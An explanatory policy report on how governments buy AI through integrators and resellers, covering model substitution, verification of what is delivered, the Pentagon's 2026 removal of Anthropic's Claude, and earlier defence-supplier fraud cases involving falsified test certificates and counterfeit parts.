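# Verifying what governments actually receive when they buy AI through intermediaries

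## What does a government get when it buys AI through an intermediary?

Governments often buy AI from firms that did not train the underlying model. The organisation that trained the model is the developer. An integrator builds a product or service around a developer's model and sells it. A reseller holds a contract with the government and passes on another firm's product, usually unchanged. Both are intermediaries when they stand between the developer and the agency that will use the system. Governments use AI bought this way for some of their most sensitive work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, and that the department had access to Claude through its contract with the software company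 Palantir.

In a hypothetical case, an agency wants an assistant that can search its files, summarise them and draft replies. An integrator offers one, and the agency orders it through a reseller because the reseller already has a contract that the agency may use. According to that contract, the assistant runs on "Model A, version 2", the integrator has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on agency documents so that it can handle the agency's forms and vocabulary, and everything runs in a government cloud, meaning data centres that a commercial host sets aside for public bodies. Staff type questions into a web page and read the answers there. If the name "Model A" appears on the page, the integrator put it there.

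### Who deals with whom

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can order from, has proposed a contract clause that sorts the firms behind an AI product into four roles. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists them as a developer, which designs or trains the model or makes it available; a system operator, which hosts and runs it; a system integrator; and a service provider. One company can fill several of these roles. A memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), since rescinded, also counted the firms that collect and label training data as part of the chain.

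In the invented case the contracts run link by link, and so does the view that each party has:

| Party | Has a contract with | Can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of Model A | The cloud host, sometimes the integrator | The model itself, its training data, the developer's own test results |
| Cloud host | The developer and the integrator | Which model files its machines load, and in what form |
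| Integrator | The cloud host and the reseller | Its own additions, the fine-tuning examples, the model's answers |
| Reseller | The integrator and the agency | The order, the licence terms, the product description |
| Agency | The reseller | The answers, its own documents, the paperwork that came with the product |

The reseller is the prime contractor here, so it answers to the government for every firm below it, but it knows the least about the model. The agency has no contract with the developer. If it wants a promise from the developer, it has to put a flow-down in the main contract. This is a duty that the prime contractor must write into its subcontracts, and the agency has to hope that each firm along the chain can get the next one to sign.

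Contractors say they often can't inspect the models they supply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade body for firms that sell commercial goods and services to the US government, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or merely use language models. It wrote that these firms have no access to a model's architecture, training data or internal logic, because developers keep these to themselves. BSA, a trade association of software companies, also complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers. Both groups were arguing for lighter duties, so they had reason to stress how little their members know. The claim is believable for a closed model, which the integrator reaches only over a network. It is weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because the integrator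 can examine the model file on its own machines, even if the training data stays secret.

### Why agencies buy this way

Speed is a large part of what a government gets when it buys AI through an intermediary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a new contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. An agency can avoid much of that wait by placing an order under an existing contract. For instance, it can order from an integrator or reseller on the General Services Administration's Schedule, a catalogue of preapproved vendors with established prices.

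Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they wanted generative AI to help local communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. They used an existing contract because they could not award a new one in time to meet their deadlines. The existing contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award.

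A firm needs vetted staff and approved facilities before it can handle classified material, but a developer without them can reach a defence customer through a contractor that has them. Intermediaries can also make a model useful inside an agency by connecting it to old databases, training staff and producing the security paperwork. When GSA asked industry early in 2026 about resellers and the value they add, it got 130 responses, and according to Washington Technology's *GSA's agenda for resellers focuses on service pricing transparency* (2026), many of them stressed expertise, services and compliance documents. That request dealt mostly with hardware, but agencies and sellers depend on intermediaries for software too. In FedScoop's *GSA leaders on OneGov*, a GSA official acknowledged how hard it is for a manufacturer that has always relied on resellers and integrators to start doing their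 work itself.

GSA says agencies have historically bought software through resellers. Since April 2025, its OneGov programme has tried to change this by seeking contracts directly with manufacturers. By August 2025 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Google agreement, which had charged each agency $0.47 for a year of the company's Gemini model, ran out in November 2026, and Google extended it again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The shift extends beyond AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) describes the Army raising one contract with a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion, likely at the expense of dozens of resellers and integrators.

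Direct contracts shorten the chain but don't necessarily remove the integrator. When the agency that runs Medicare bought from Amazon Web Services through OneGov, the contractor GDIT still did the integration, now as Amazon's subcontractor. According to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop, Amazon answered directly for the price and the platform, and the integrator delivered the implementation. The government therefore has a contract with the company that runs the platform, but it still needs to check what the integrator adds.

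No official source reports how much AI the US government buys through intermediaries. The nearest count is the inventory of AI uses that agencies send to OMB each year, which listed 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most entries don't say how the system was developed. Among the more than 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors, alone or with agency staff, had developed about 63% of the systems and 72% of those in full use. A "contractor" here may be an integrator or the developer itself, so these figures don't show how many systems agencies bought through intermediaries.

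Agencies' AI inventories also miss the biggest buyer, the Defense Department. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts it and the intelligence agencies from listing their AI uses individually. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 for descriptions that mention AI and found 1,743, with $7.2 billion committed so far. The Defense Department held about 99% of the contracts' potential value. Large established vendors now dominate that market after the entry of firms such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services, which are known mainly for building systems for clients. Much of the money therefore seems likely to pass through integrators, but a search of contract descriptions can't show how much, and it misses any product whose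 contract description doesn't mention AI.

### What can change while the name stays the same

The agency's staff use a deployed system, which is a model together with its instructions, filters, data sources and hosting. Agencies mostly rent such systems. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, in which the vendor supplies the AI's output on an ongoing basis. The agency in the invented case therefore never holds a copy of Model A. Its software sends requests to a network address, called an endpoint, and receives answers. The system behind that address has several layers, and different firms control them.

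The lowest layer of the product is the model's weights, the numbers, set by the developer through training, that determine how the model behaves. The developer keeps the weights if the model is closed, and replaces them from time to time. Some services let a customer request a model by its family name alone and then supply the newest version. An order for "Model A" could therefore bring one set of weights in March and another in June. An order for "Model A, version 2" is safer, provided that the integrator's software also requests version 2.

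Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds a small set of new ones that work alongside them. The integrator chooses the training examples. The developer or host of a closed model usually runs the training on its own machines and gives the integrator a new endpoint, while an integrator using an open-weight model can do everything in-house. The integrator can later fine-tune again on different examples, or switch to a different base model (the one it starts with before making its own changes), without changing the assistant's name. A cheaper open-weight model fine-tuned on the same agency documents would pick up much of the same vocabulary.

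Quantisation saves money by storing a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so it needs fewer of the expensive chips that run it. However, 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75, the 16 values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25, and no weight in the group changes by more than 0.05. But billions of weights change at once, which can slightly shift the odds of the model choosing a particular word. Because the model writes one word or fragment at a time, and each choice depends on those before it, a slight shift at one point can change the rest of the answer. The loss in quality is often too small for a user to notice, but it can matter on rare or difficult questions, and an average score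 hides this. Whoever runs the model decides whether to quantise it. This is usually the host, which may never tell the integrator.

The system also includes layers around the model that do not change its weights. Standing instructions are text that the integrator's software places before every user's request, such as "answer only from the agency's files". Safety filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and the developer, the host and the integrator may each run their own. The integrator can rewrite its instructions or loosen its filter within a few hours.

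A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, based on difficulty, cost or how busy each model is. The incentive to use one is financial. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of leading models often cost much more than the old ones. An assistant described as running on Model A, version 2, could send its hardest questions to that model and everything else to a cheaper one, which would make the description only partly true.

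The last layer is the retrieved documents. Before the model answers, the integrator's software searches the agency's files and adds selected passages to the request. A change to that search can turn a right answer into a wrong one even if every other layer stays the same.

How much the upper layers matter is disputed. The Coalition argued that a system's accuracy and neutrality depend substantially on the developer's training data and weights, and that an integrator should not pay for faults in them. This is partly right, because a standing instruction (also called a system prompt) can't give a model knowledge it lacks. But GSA's draft lists fine-tuning, retrieved references and system prompts among the ways a contractor could slant a model's answers, and an instruction to leave out one side of a question would slant them immediately.

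Any of these changes can amount to substitution, which means serving a different model from the one the contract names, or an altered version of it, whether or not anyone intended to. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA asked the public whether its draft adequately addresses foreign-controlled models where a change to the model could covertly affect the government's data or decisions while the contracting company stays the same.

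### Why a developer's safety tests may not carry over

A developer's safety report describes one version of a model in one configuration, which includes the weights, their precision, the instructions given to the model, and whether filters are on. Suppose the developer of Model A reports that version 2 refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a crime with the developer's own filter running. The agency investigates crime, and the integrator turns the filter off because it blocks ordinary casework. The developer's result is still accurate for the configuration it tested, but nobody knows how many of those requests the agency's configuration would refuse.

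How well the developer's test results apply to the delivered system depends on what the integrator changed. If it changed only the standing instructions, tests of what the model knows should still be fairly reliable because the weights are the same, but tests of what it refuses are less so. Fine-tuning can change both what the model knows and what it refuses. It adjusts the same weights that produce refusals, and training on case files does nothing in particular to preserve them. An integrator may also add a filter that makes the system safer than the developer's report suggests. Someone has to test the delivered system to find out how its behavior has changed.

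Even an unmodified model can perform differently in a new setting. Emergency-management officials told GAO that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and that they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. OMB's current guidance accordingly tells agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles real use as closely as possible, a test that a developer that has never seen the agency's files cannot have run.

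### Five claims to check

The agency's contract for the document assistant rests on five claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Identity: the model behind the endpoint is the one in the contract, and it answers every request, with no other model taking a share.
2. Lineage: the fine-tuned model was built from Model A, version 2, and from no other base model.
3. Alterations: the integrator fine-tuned the model on agency documents and made no changes that it has not declared, whether to the weights, their precision, the instructions or the filters.
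4. Safety testing: the test results that came with the product apply to this version in this configuration, or someone has repeated the tests on what the integrator delivered.
5. Sameness over time: the system that answers in the tenth month is the one that passed the agency's acceptance test, the check a delivery must pass before the government agrees that it meets the contract, or else the agency knows what has changed.

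## Do governments know which models are inside the products they buy?

In 2026 the US Defense Department set out to find one model, Anthropic's Claude, and remove it from its own systems and its contractors' work. The department knew where the main copies were because it had tested and approved them, but it knew much less about its contractors' products and had to ask the contractors to check them.

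Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human involvement, because it considered the model unsafe for either. According to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026), the Pentagon held that the military must be free to use technology for all lawful purposes and that no vendor may restrict that use.

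### How Claude reached classified systems

Claude entered the military's classified networks through the intermediaries Palantir and Amazon Web Services, and became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run there, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Palantir, the integrator, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, described Maven as using multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools, so Palantir could not replace Claude just by pointing the software at another endpoint.

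According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025. Once Anthropic handed a model to the department or to a prime contractor, it could not open, alter or shut down the model, or read the department's prompts. To replace a model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the cloud hosts and the department tested before approving it for use.

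The department was in a fairly good position with these copies because it knew which model it had, and the developer could not quietly swap it remotely. But the same separation meant that Anthropic could hardly have told the department where Claude was in use, since a developer knows its own customers but may know nothing about what they have built.

The court also noted that defence contractors supply products which integrate Claude, or which they created using Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". A product may send requests to Claude every time someone uses it, or it may contain no model because the contractor's engineers only used Claude to write its code. Testing the finished product might reveal a model that is still answering requests, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model wrote the code.

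A product can have the right model name but the wrong version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic had to work with third-party partners and the government to fix this.

### Asking the contractors

On 25 February, two days before it announced any penalty, the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the department planned to ask "all the traditional primes", meaning the large contractors that supply aircraft and weapons.

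Boeing's defence division said publicly that it had no active contracts with Anthropic, but a supplier could still have been using Claude in something it delivered to Boeing. A few days later, Lockheed Martin said it expected minimal impacts because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models. That explains how easily it could switch models, but not where, if anywhere, it was using Claude. Both firms may have told the department more in private.

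Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk" and signed the formal designation on 3 March. Within days the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Units were to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

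To sign such a certificate honestly, a contractor had to know which of its tools relied on Claude and which of those it used on defence contracts. The second point mattered because the department had narrowed the ban to defence work, after Hegseth first barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post reported that Microsoft kept Claude available to customers other than the department through its office software and its programming platform, GitHub. A defence contractor could therefore have had access to Claude through a subscription it thought of as a Microsoft product.

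Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted by Alper, thought most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. They might struggle even to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Small failures at each link of a supply chain add up quickly when the buyer wants a guarantee that something is absent. Suppose that Claude sits inside a tool three firms below the prime contractor, and that each of those firms has a 90% chance of asking the right question and passing back a correct answer. The prime contractor then has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of learning about the tool. That may be enough for a rough picture, but to certify full compliance, the contractor must find every such tool. If there are ten, each on its own chain, the chance of finding them all is only about 4%. The 90% is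 invented, and real chains share suppliers, which changes the result.

The detailed search came late. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, some of whom it had already contacted, asking them to find all use of Anthropic's products in their systems. They had until 1 August to report what they found and until 1 September to remove it.

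Contractors reported through an online form, so they could disclose only what they had discovered. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies subcontract to one another so much that the user of an application may not be able to tell whether it relies on Anthropic. An honest firm that had overlooked a supplier's use of Claude would have given the same answer as a firm with no Claude at all.

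Civilian agencies, which President Trump had ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, had similar trouble. The court's order quotes State Department messages telling staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", so someone there knew that Anthropic was a subcontractor. The Department of Health and Human Services, however, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" after announcing that it was disabling Claude. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. Such blocks stop employees from opening Claude directly, but they don't stop a vendor's own servers from sending an employee's question to Claude and returning the answer under the vendor's name.

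### How long replacement took

On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would use Maven without Claude.

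Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. He told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The original plan was to finish by the end of August. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several different systems.

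Maven shows that a government can change the model inside a product without changing the product's name. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the department had used Claude through Maven for intelligence analysis and had to migrate to other models. Michael, an official who had fought Anthropic for months, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. His impressions don't show whether analyses became more or less accurate. In this case, the buyer knew about the change because it had ordered it.

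Michael's 90% can only cover the uses the department has found. The removal of Claude from Maven is well supported because the department and Palantir both knew it was there. But outsiders can't tell from these figures whether every contractor found all its uses.

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The department relied on two laws, and two courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the designation under the first law was illegal and amounted to retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A week later Michael insisted that the label still applied to the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

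The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. hears challenges to designations under it. On 25 September that court sided with the department by two votes to one. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, describes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonably restrictive.

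On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. For now the exclusion stands, and the department has stopped using Claude. If the ruling is upheld, other developers that put limits in their licences could also be excluded, and agencies may again have to find a model at short notice.

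### AI inside a consultant's report

A government can also receive a model's work without buying an AI product. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

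The department put a corrected version online in October. That version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The department was closer to the model than most buyers are. According to the corrected report, it held the licence for the tools, and they ran in its own Azure account. Usage records might have shown that someone had called GPT-4o, but not which paragraphs came from it. Rudge didn't need to identify the model to find the errors, because he knew the literature and could see that some of the report's citations were made up. But a report with accurate footnotes and AI-written analysis would have passed the same check.

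### What audits and surveys have found

Neither case shows how common such gaps are. Audits give some idea, but they mostly examine agencies' records of their AI. GAO reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data in them. Most entries for 2025 still omit how the system was developed, and an agency that hasn't recorded whether it built or bought a system is unlikely to have recorded its base model. Staff may still know which model it is, so an empty field is stronger evidence of poor records than of ignorance.

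Financial regulators have asked firms about this more directly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that responded, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which accounted for a third of all uses.

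The comparison with government is loose because the figures are two years old, the firms assessed themselves, and a bank could know exactly which model it has but have little idea how it works. Still, regulators expect these firms to manage the risks of outside suppliers, and fewer than half claimed to understand fully what they were running. There is no obvious reason to expect better from an agency that buys through a reseller.

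### Three reasons why a buyer may not know

Sometimes the buyer doesn't know because it never asked. The Pentagon seems not to have asked many of its contractors before February 2026, since it began to survey the large ones only when it was about to ban the model. An agency can easily avoid this by asking before it signs, while it can still choose another seller. Getting the information afterwards is harder, as the emergency-management officials found when their existing contract limited the terms they could add.

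In other cases the intermediary does not know the answer. Turner's worry about certificates concerned this problem, and a reseller that has only a product description is in the same position. Asking such a firm again, or more sternly, produces a more confident signed assurance but no new information. The firm has to get the answer from its own supplier, perhaps as a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components), and someone further down the supply chain must have written that list correctly.

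An intermediary may also know which model it used and not disclose it. Deloitte's team knew that it had used GPT-4o, but the July report didn't mention it. The omission may not have been meant to deceive, since a firm may think the detail unimportant or may not have been told to disclose it. A contractor that depended on Claude in 2026 had a stronger motive for silence, because an honest report obliged it to rebuild part of its product or ask for an exemption. This doesn't show that any contractor hid its use of Claude, but the department was relying on answers from firms that stood to lose by answering honestly.

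The three can look identical to the buyer, since in each case the paperwork does not name a model. They can also overlap. A contractor that suspects a supplier of using a banned model may decide not to ask, so it can keep truthfully saying it does not know.

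## How did defence suppliers pass off false goods, and how were they caught?

The US government relied on suppliers' signed statements long before it bought AI. It can't test every piece of metal or every chip in a weapon, so for many parts it accepts the manufacturer's certificate, or the label and serial number on the box. In three criminal cases, suppliers falsified these for more than eight years, and in the longest case for 32. In a fourth case, government investigators posed as a buyer and ordered electronic parts to see what sellers would send.

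### Test results that the seller could rewrite

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy set standards for strength and toughness so that the steel would survive a collision, for example. The foundry tested the steel in its own laboratory, and Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, changed failing results to passing ones. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this for more than 240 productions of steel over 32 years. Those productions made up about half of Bradken's castings for the Navy, and the steel went to 30 submarines.

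The Department of Justice alleged that Bradken billed the shipbuilders as if the steel met the Navy's specification, and that the shipbuilders then billed the Navy. A shipbuilder could therefore pass on a false claim without knowing it.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered the test cards. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers had known before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud, and later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the same office's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Bradken paid $10,896,924. By February 2022 the Navy had spent almost $14 million, and its engineers had put 50,000 hours into working out how dangerous the castings were. The judge who sentenced Thomas to 30 months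 in prison called her offence "a crime of pride and ego", because she thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

Sapa Profiles, later called Hydro Extrusion Portland, had a more ordinary motive for falsifying test results. It made aluminium extrusions at plants in Portland, Oregon, by pushing metal through a shaped opening. For each lot, a machine stretched a small sample until it broke and measured the force. If the sample failed the test, the company was supposed to test again or scrap the metal, which cost money and delayed production. The staff who led the falsification received bonuses that depended partly on production.

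Sapa's parent company admitted the details in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. From 1996 to about 2006, a plant manager and his staff altered about 2,019 results by hand, for example by changing a 1 to a 7. Dennis Balius, who supervised the testing laboratory, led a separate practice of altering results on the computer, which lasted until September 2015 and produced at least 4,126 false results. Each shipment came with a certificate showing the false passing results.

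Sapa also falsified results from an outside laboratory. In May 2002, after two batches for a government order had failed, it made a third and sent four samples to the laboratory, where all four failed. The tests were sound, but the buyers received the results through Sapa, where staff changed a failing 5 to a passing 8 on one form, whited out another failing result and issued passing certificates. Metal from that lot ended up with the Missile Defense Agency.

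Audits did not help much either. Balius told technicians to run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed, and to slow it down before customers or auditors came. He also audited the other plant, where the manager told an employee to keep him away from a filing cabinet that held the altered forms. This made the employee curious, so he or she looked inside and reported the forms to Balius, who by then was altering results too.

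Several people raised the problem inside the company. The same employee went to the quality manager, who said that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a technician wrote to the main plant's manager about faking tests, adding "I couldn't look a customer in the eye". The plant manager passed the complaint to the quality manager, and the practice continued.

NASA's inspector general was investigating by April 2013, when the office sent Sapa a subpoena. Sapa first produced black-and-white scans of its test forms, which did not clearly show the changes. In 2014 investigators asked for the originals, and the company's lawyers saw that some numbers were in a different colour of ink; the plant manager was colour-blind. Balius kept quiet about the computer alterations when the lawyers interviewed him, and the company's quality department and lawyers discovered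 them only in the summer of 2015.

Sapa made about $1.8 million in profit on the orders with false results. The Missile Defense Agency put the cost of replacing its parts at $15.3 million, and NASA put its investigation and related costs at $9 million. The company agreed to pay $46 million to the government and commercial customers.

The largest and most disputed loss was NASA's. In 2009 and 2011, it lost two science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory, because the shell protecting each one failed to come off the rocket during launch. NASA traced both failures to Sapa's aluminium, which formed part of a joint designed to break on command, and put the loss at more than $700 million. Sapa disputes this, and no court has decided the question. The false certificates are beyond doubt, but the company's admissions don't mention the launches, and the link to the two failures rests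 on NASA's technical judgment. According to NASA's summary of the Glory accident, investigators had no wreckage to examine, so they relied on tests of similar hardware, simulations and signals sent during the flights.

NASA's director for launch services said that the agency requires and pays suppliers to test and certify certain components because it "is not able to retest every single component". NASA therefore chose to rely on Sapa's paperwork to save effort.

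### Real serial numbers on counterfeit goods

Onur Aksoy sold network equipment that appeared to be new and made by Cisco. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong typically took older, cheaper Cisco devices, some discarded, and modified them to look like more expensive models. They added pirated software and unreliable parts, including components that bypassed Cisco's hardware authenticity checks, and supplied matching labels, manuals and boxes. Aksoy ran the business through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay.

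A buyer who checked the serial number could still be fooled. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Indictment* (2022), the suppliers often used serial numbers from genuine Cisco products. Aksoy's staff used an account registered to a business supposedly in Bolivia to check numbers with Cisco's online tool, which showed whether a device with a given number already had a support contract. This helped them avoid numbers that would expose the goods as fake. They still made mistakes. In 2019 one of them photographed two boxes with the same serial number, and another asked how they had failed to catch it.

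The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reported in *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) that the devices reached classified information systems and platforms supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, Apache helicopters and B-52 bombers. The IPR Center, which coordinates US government investigations of counterfeiting, lists the Navy, the State Department, the FBI and Boeing among the users. Some of Aksoy's customers were resellers, who passed on complaints from the people using the equipment. The indictment does not trace any military device through a second reseller, so the number of firms between Aksoy and a given base is unknown.

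There were many warnings about Aksoy's scheme, which the indictment dates from August 2013 to April 2022. Customers complained that devices were broken, used or counterfeit. Cisco sent seven letters demanding that he stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two with forged documents. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but these held only about 860 devices, while his Amazon storefronts alone sold about 61,310. After a seizure, he often ordered from the same supplier again. Investigators opened their case in 2016 after identifying his business as the largest importer of suspected counterfeit Cisco goods. They searched his warehouse in July 2021.

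Aksoy took in more than $100 million and agreed to pay Cisco the same amount. The Justice Department estimated in its announcement of the charges, *CEO of Dozens of Companies and Entities Charged in Scheme to Traffic* (2022), that genuine versions of the goods would have sold for over $1 billion. At sentencing, prosecutors put that value at hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither estimate includes users' losses from equipment failures, which in some cases came to tens of thousands of dollars each.

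Aksoy's prices, which were up to 88% below Cisco's list price, were another clue. Low prices are a less reliable clue for AI, because developers sometimes sell to the government for almost nothing, as Google did with Gemini.

For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators posed as a buyer. They invented a company, with fictitious staff and a website, and applied to join three online marketplaces for electronic parts. Two accepted the company, and none of the three contacted its references. Between August 2011 and February 2012, GAO bought 16 military-grade parts, asking for new parts in original packaging and choosing among the lowest offers.

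None of the 16 parts GAO bought was legitimate. For five orders, GAO specified manufacturing dates after the real manufacturer had stopped making the part, and the sellers sent parts with false dates. For four others, it used part numbers that belonged to no real product, and sellers still sent parts. A laboratory tested the other 12 parts, including the five with impossible dates, and judged all of them "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. One was supposed to be a component that at least 63 US weapon systems have used, but a solvent revealed traces of another manufacturer's name and a different part number beneath the part's surface.

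The laboratory ran seven tests on every one of those 12 parts:

| Test | What it checked | Parts that failed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, uneven colours, poor markings | 12 |
| Electron microscope | Signs that someone had sanded off the old markings | 10 |
| Opening the part | Whether the chips inside were correct and matched one another | 9 |
| X-ray analysis of materials | Which metals the part contained | 6 |
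| X-ray imaging | Internal structure | 3 |
| Measurement | Size and shape | 1 |
| Solderability | Whether the part would solder properly | 1 |

Eleven of the 12 suspect parts would have soldered into a circuit board without trouble, so a buyer who checked only fit and soldering would have accepted nearly all of them. Close inspection for signs of tampering exposed all 12. GAO reported no financial loss because it had bought the parts only to test them.

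### How the rules for electronic parts assign the risk

Section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012 became law before GAO had finished, less than two months after it gave its preliminary findings. The section required the Defense Department to write rules against counterfeit electronics, and the department put them into two contract clauses in its purchasing regulations (DFARS).

Under DFARS 252.246-7008, "Sources of Electronic Parts", contractors should buy from the original manufacturer, a seller the manufacturer has authorised, or a supplier that buys only from those two. If the part is not available from any of these sources, a contractor may use another supplier it has vetted, but it is then responsible for the part's authenticity. A contractor that is not the manufacturer or an authorised seller must also be able to trace the part from the original manufacturer to the government's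 acceptance of the product. If it can't, it must inspect, test and authenticate the part itself.

A contractor that cannot get a part from an approved source must also notify the government's contracting officer in writing. The National Law Review describes this as reversing "let the buyer beware", since the supplier now has to worry about where its parts came from. The clause, as the Department of Defense proposed it in 2015, applied these duties to contractors and subcontractors at every tier.

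DFARS 252.246-7007, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), covers a contractor's internal procedures. Its main duties apply only to firms subject to the federal Cost Accounting Standards, bookkeeping rules mostly for large defence contracts. These firms must maintain a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits and pass its requirements on to every subcontractor that buys or sells electronic parts for the work. The government can withhold payments if the system is inadequate.

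A related cost rule generally stops a contractor from charging the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them. It makes an exception if the contractor had an approved detection system, got the part from a permitted source or from the government itself, and reported the problem promptly. A contractor that buys cheaply from an unknown seller therefore risks having to pay for the repair, even if the seller deceived it. This gives the contractor a reason to ask questions that a reseller might otherwise avoid.

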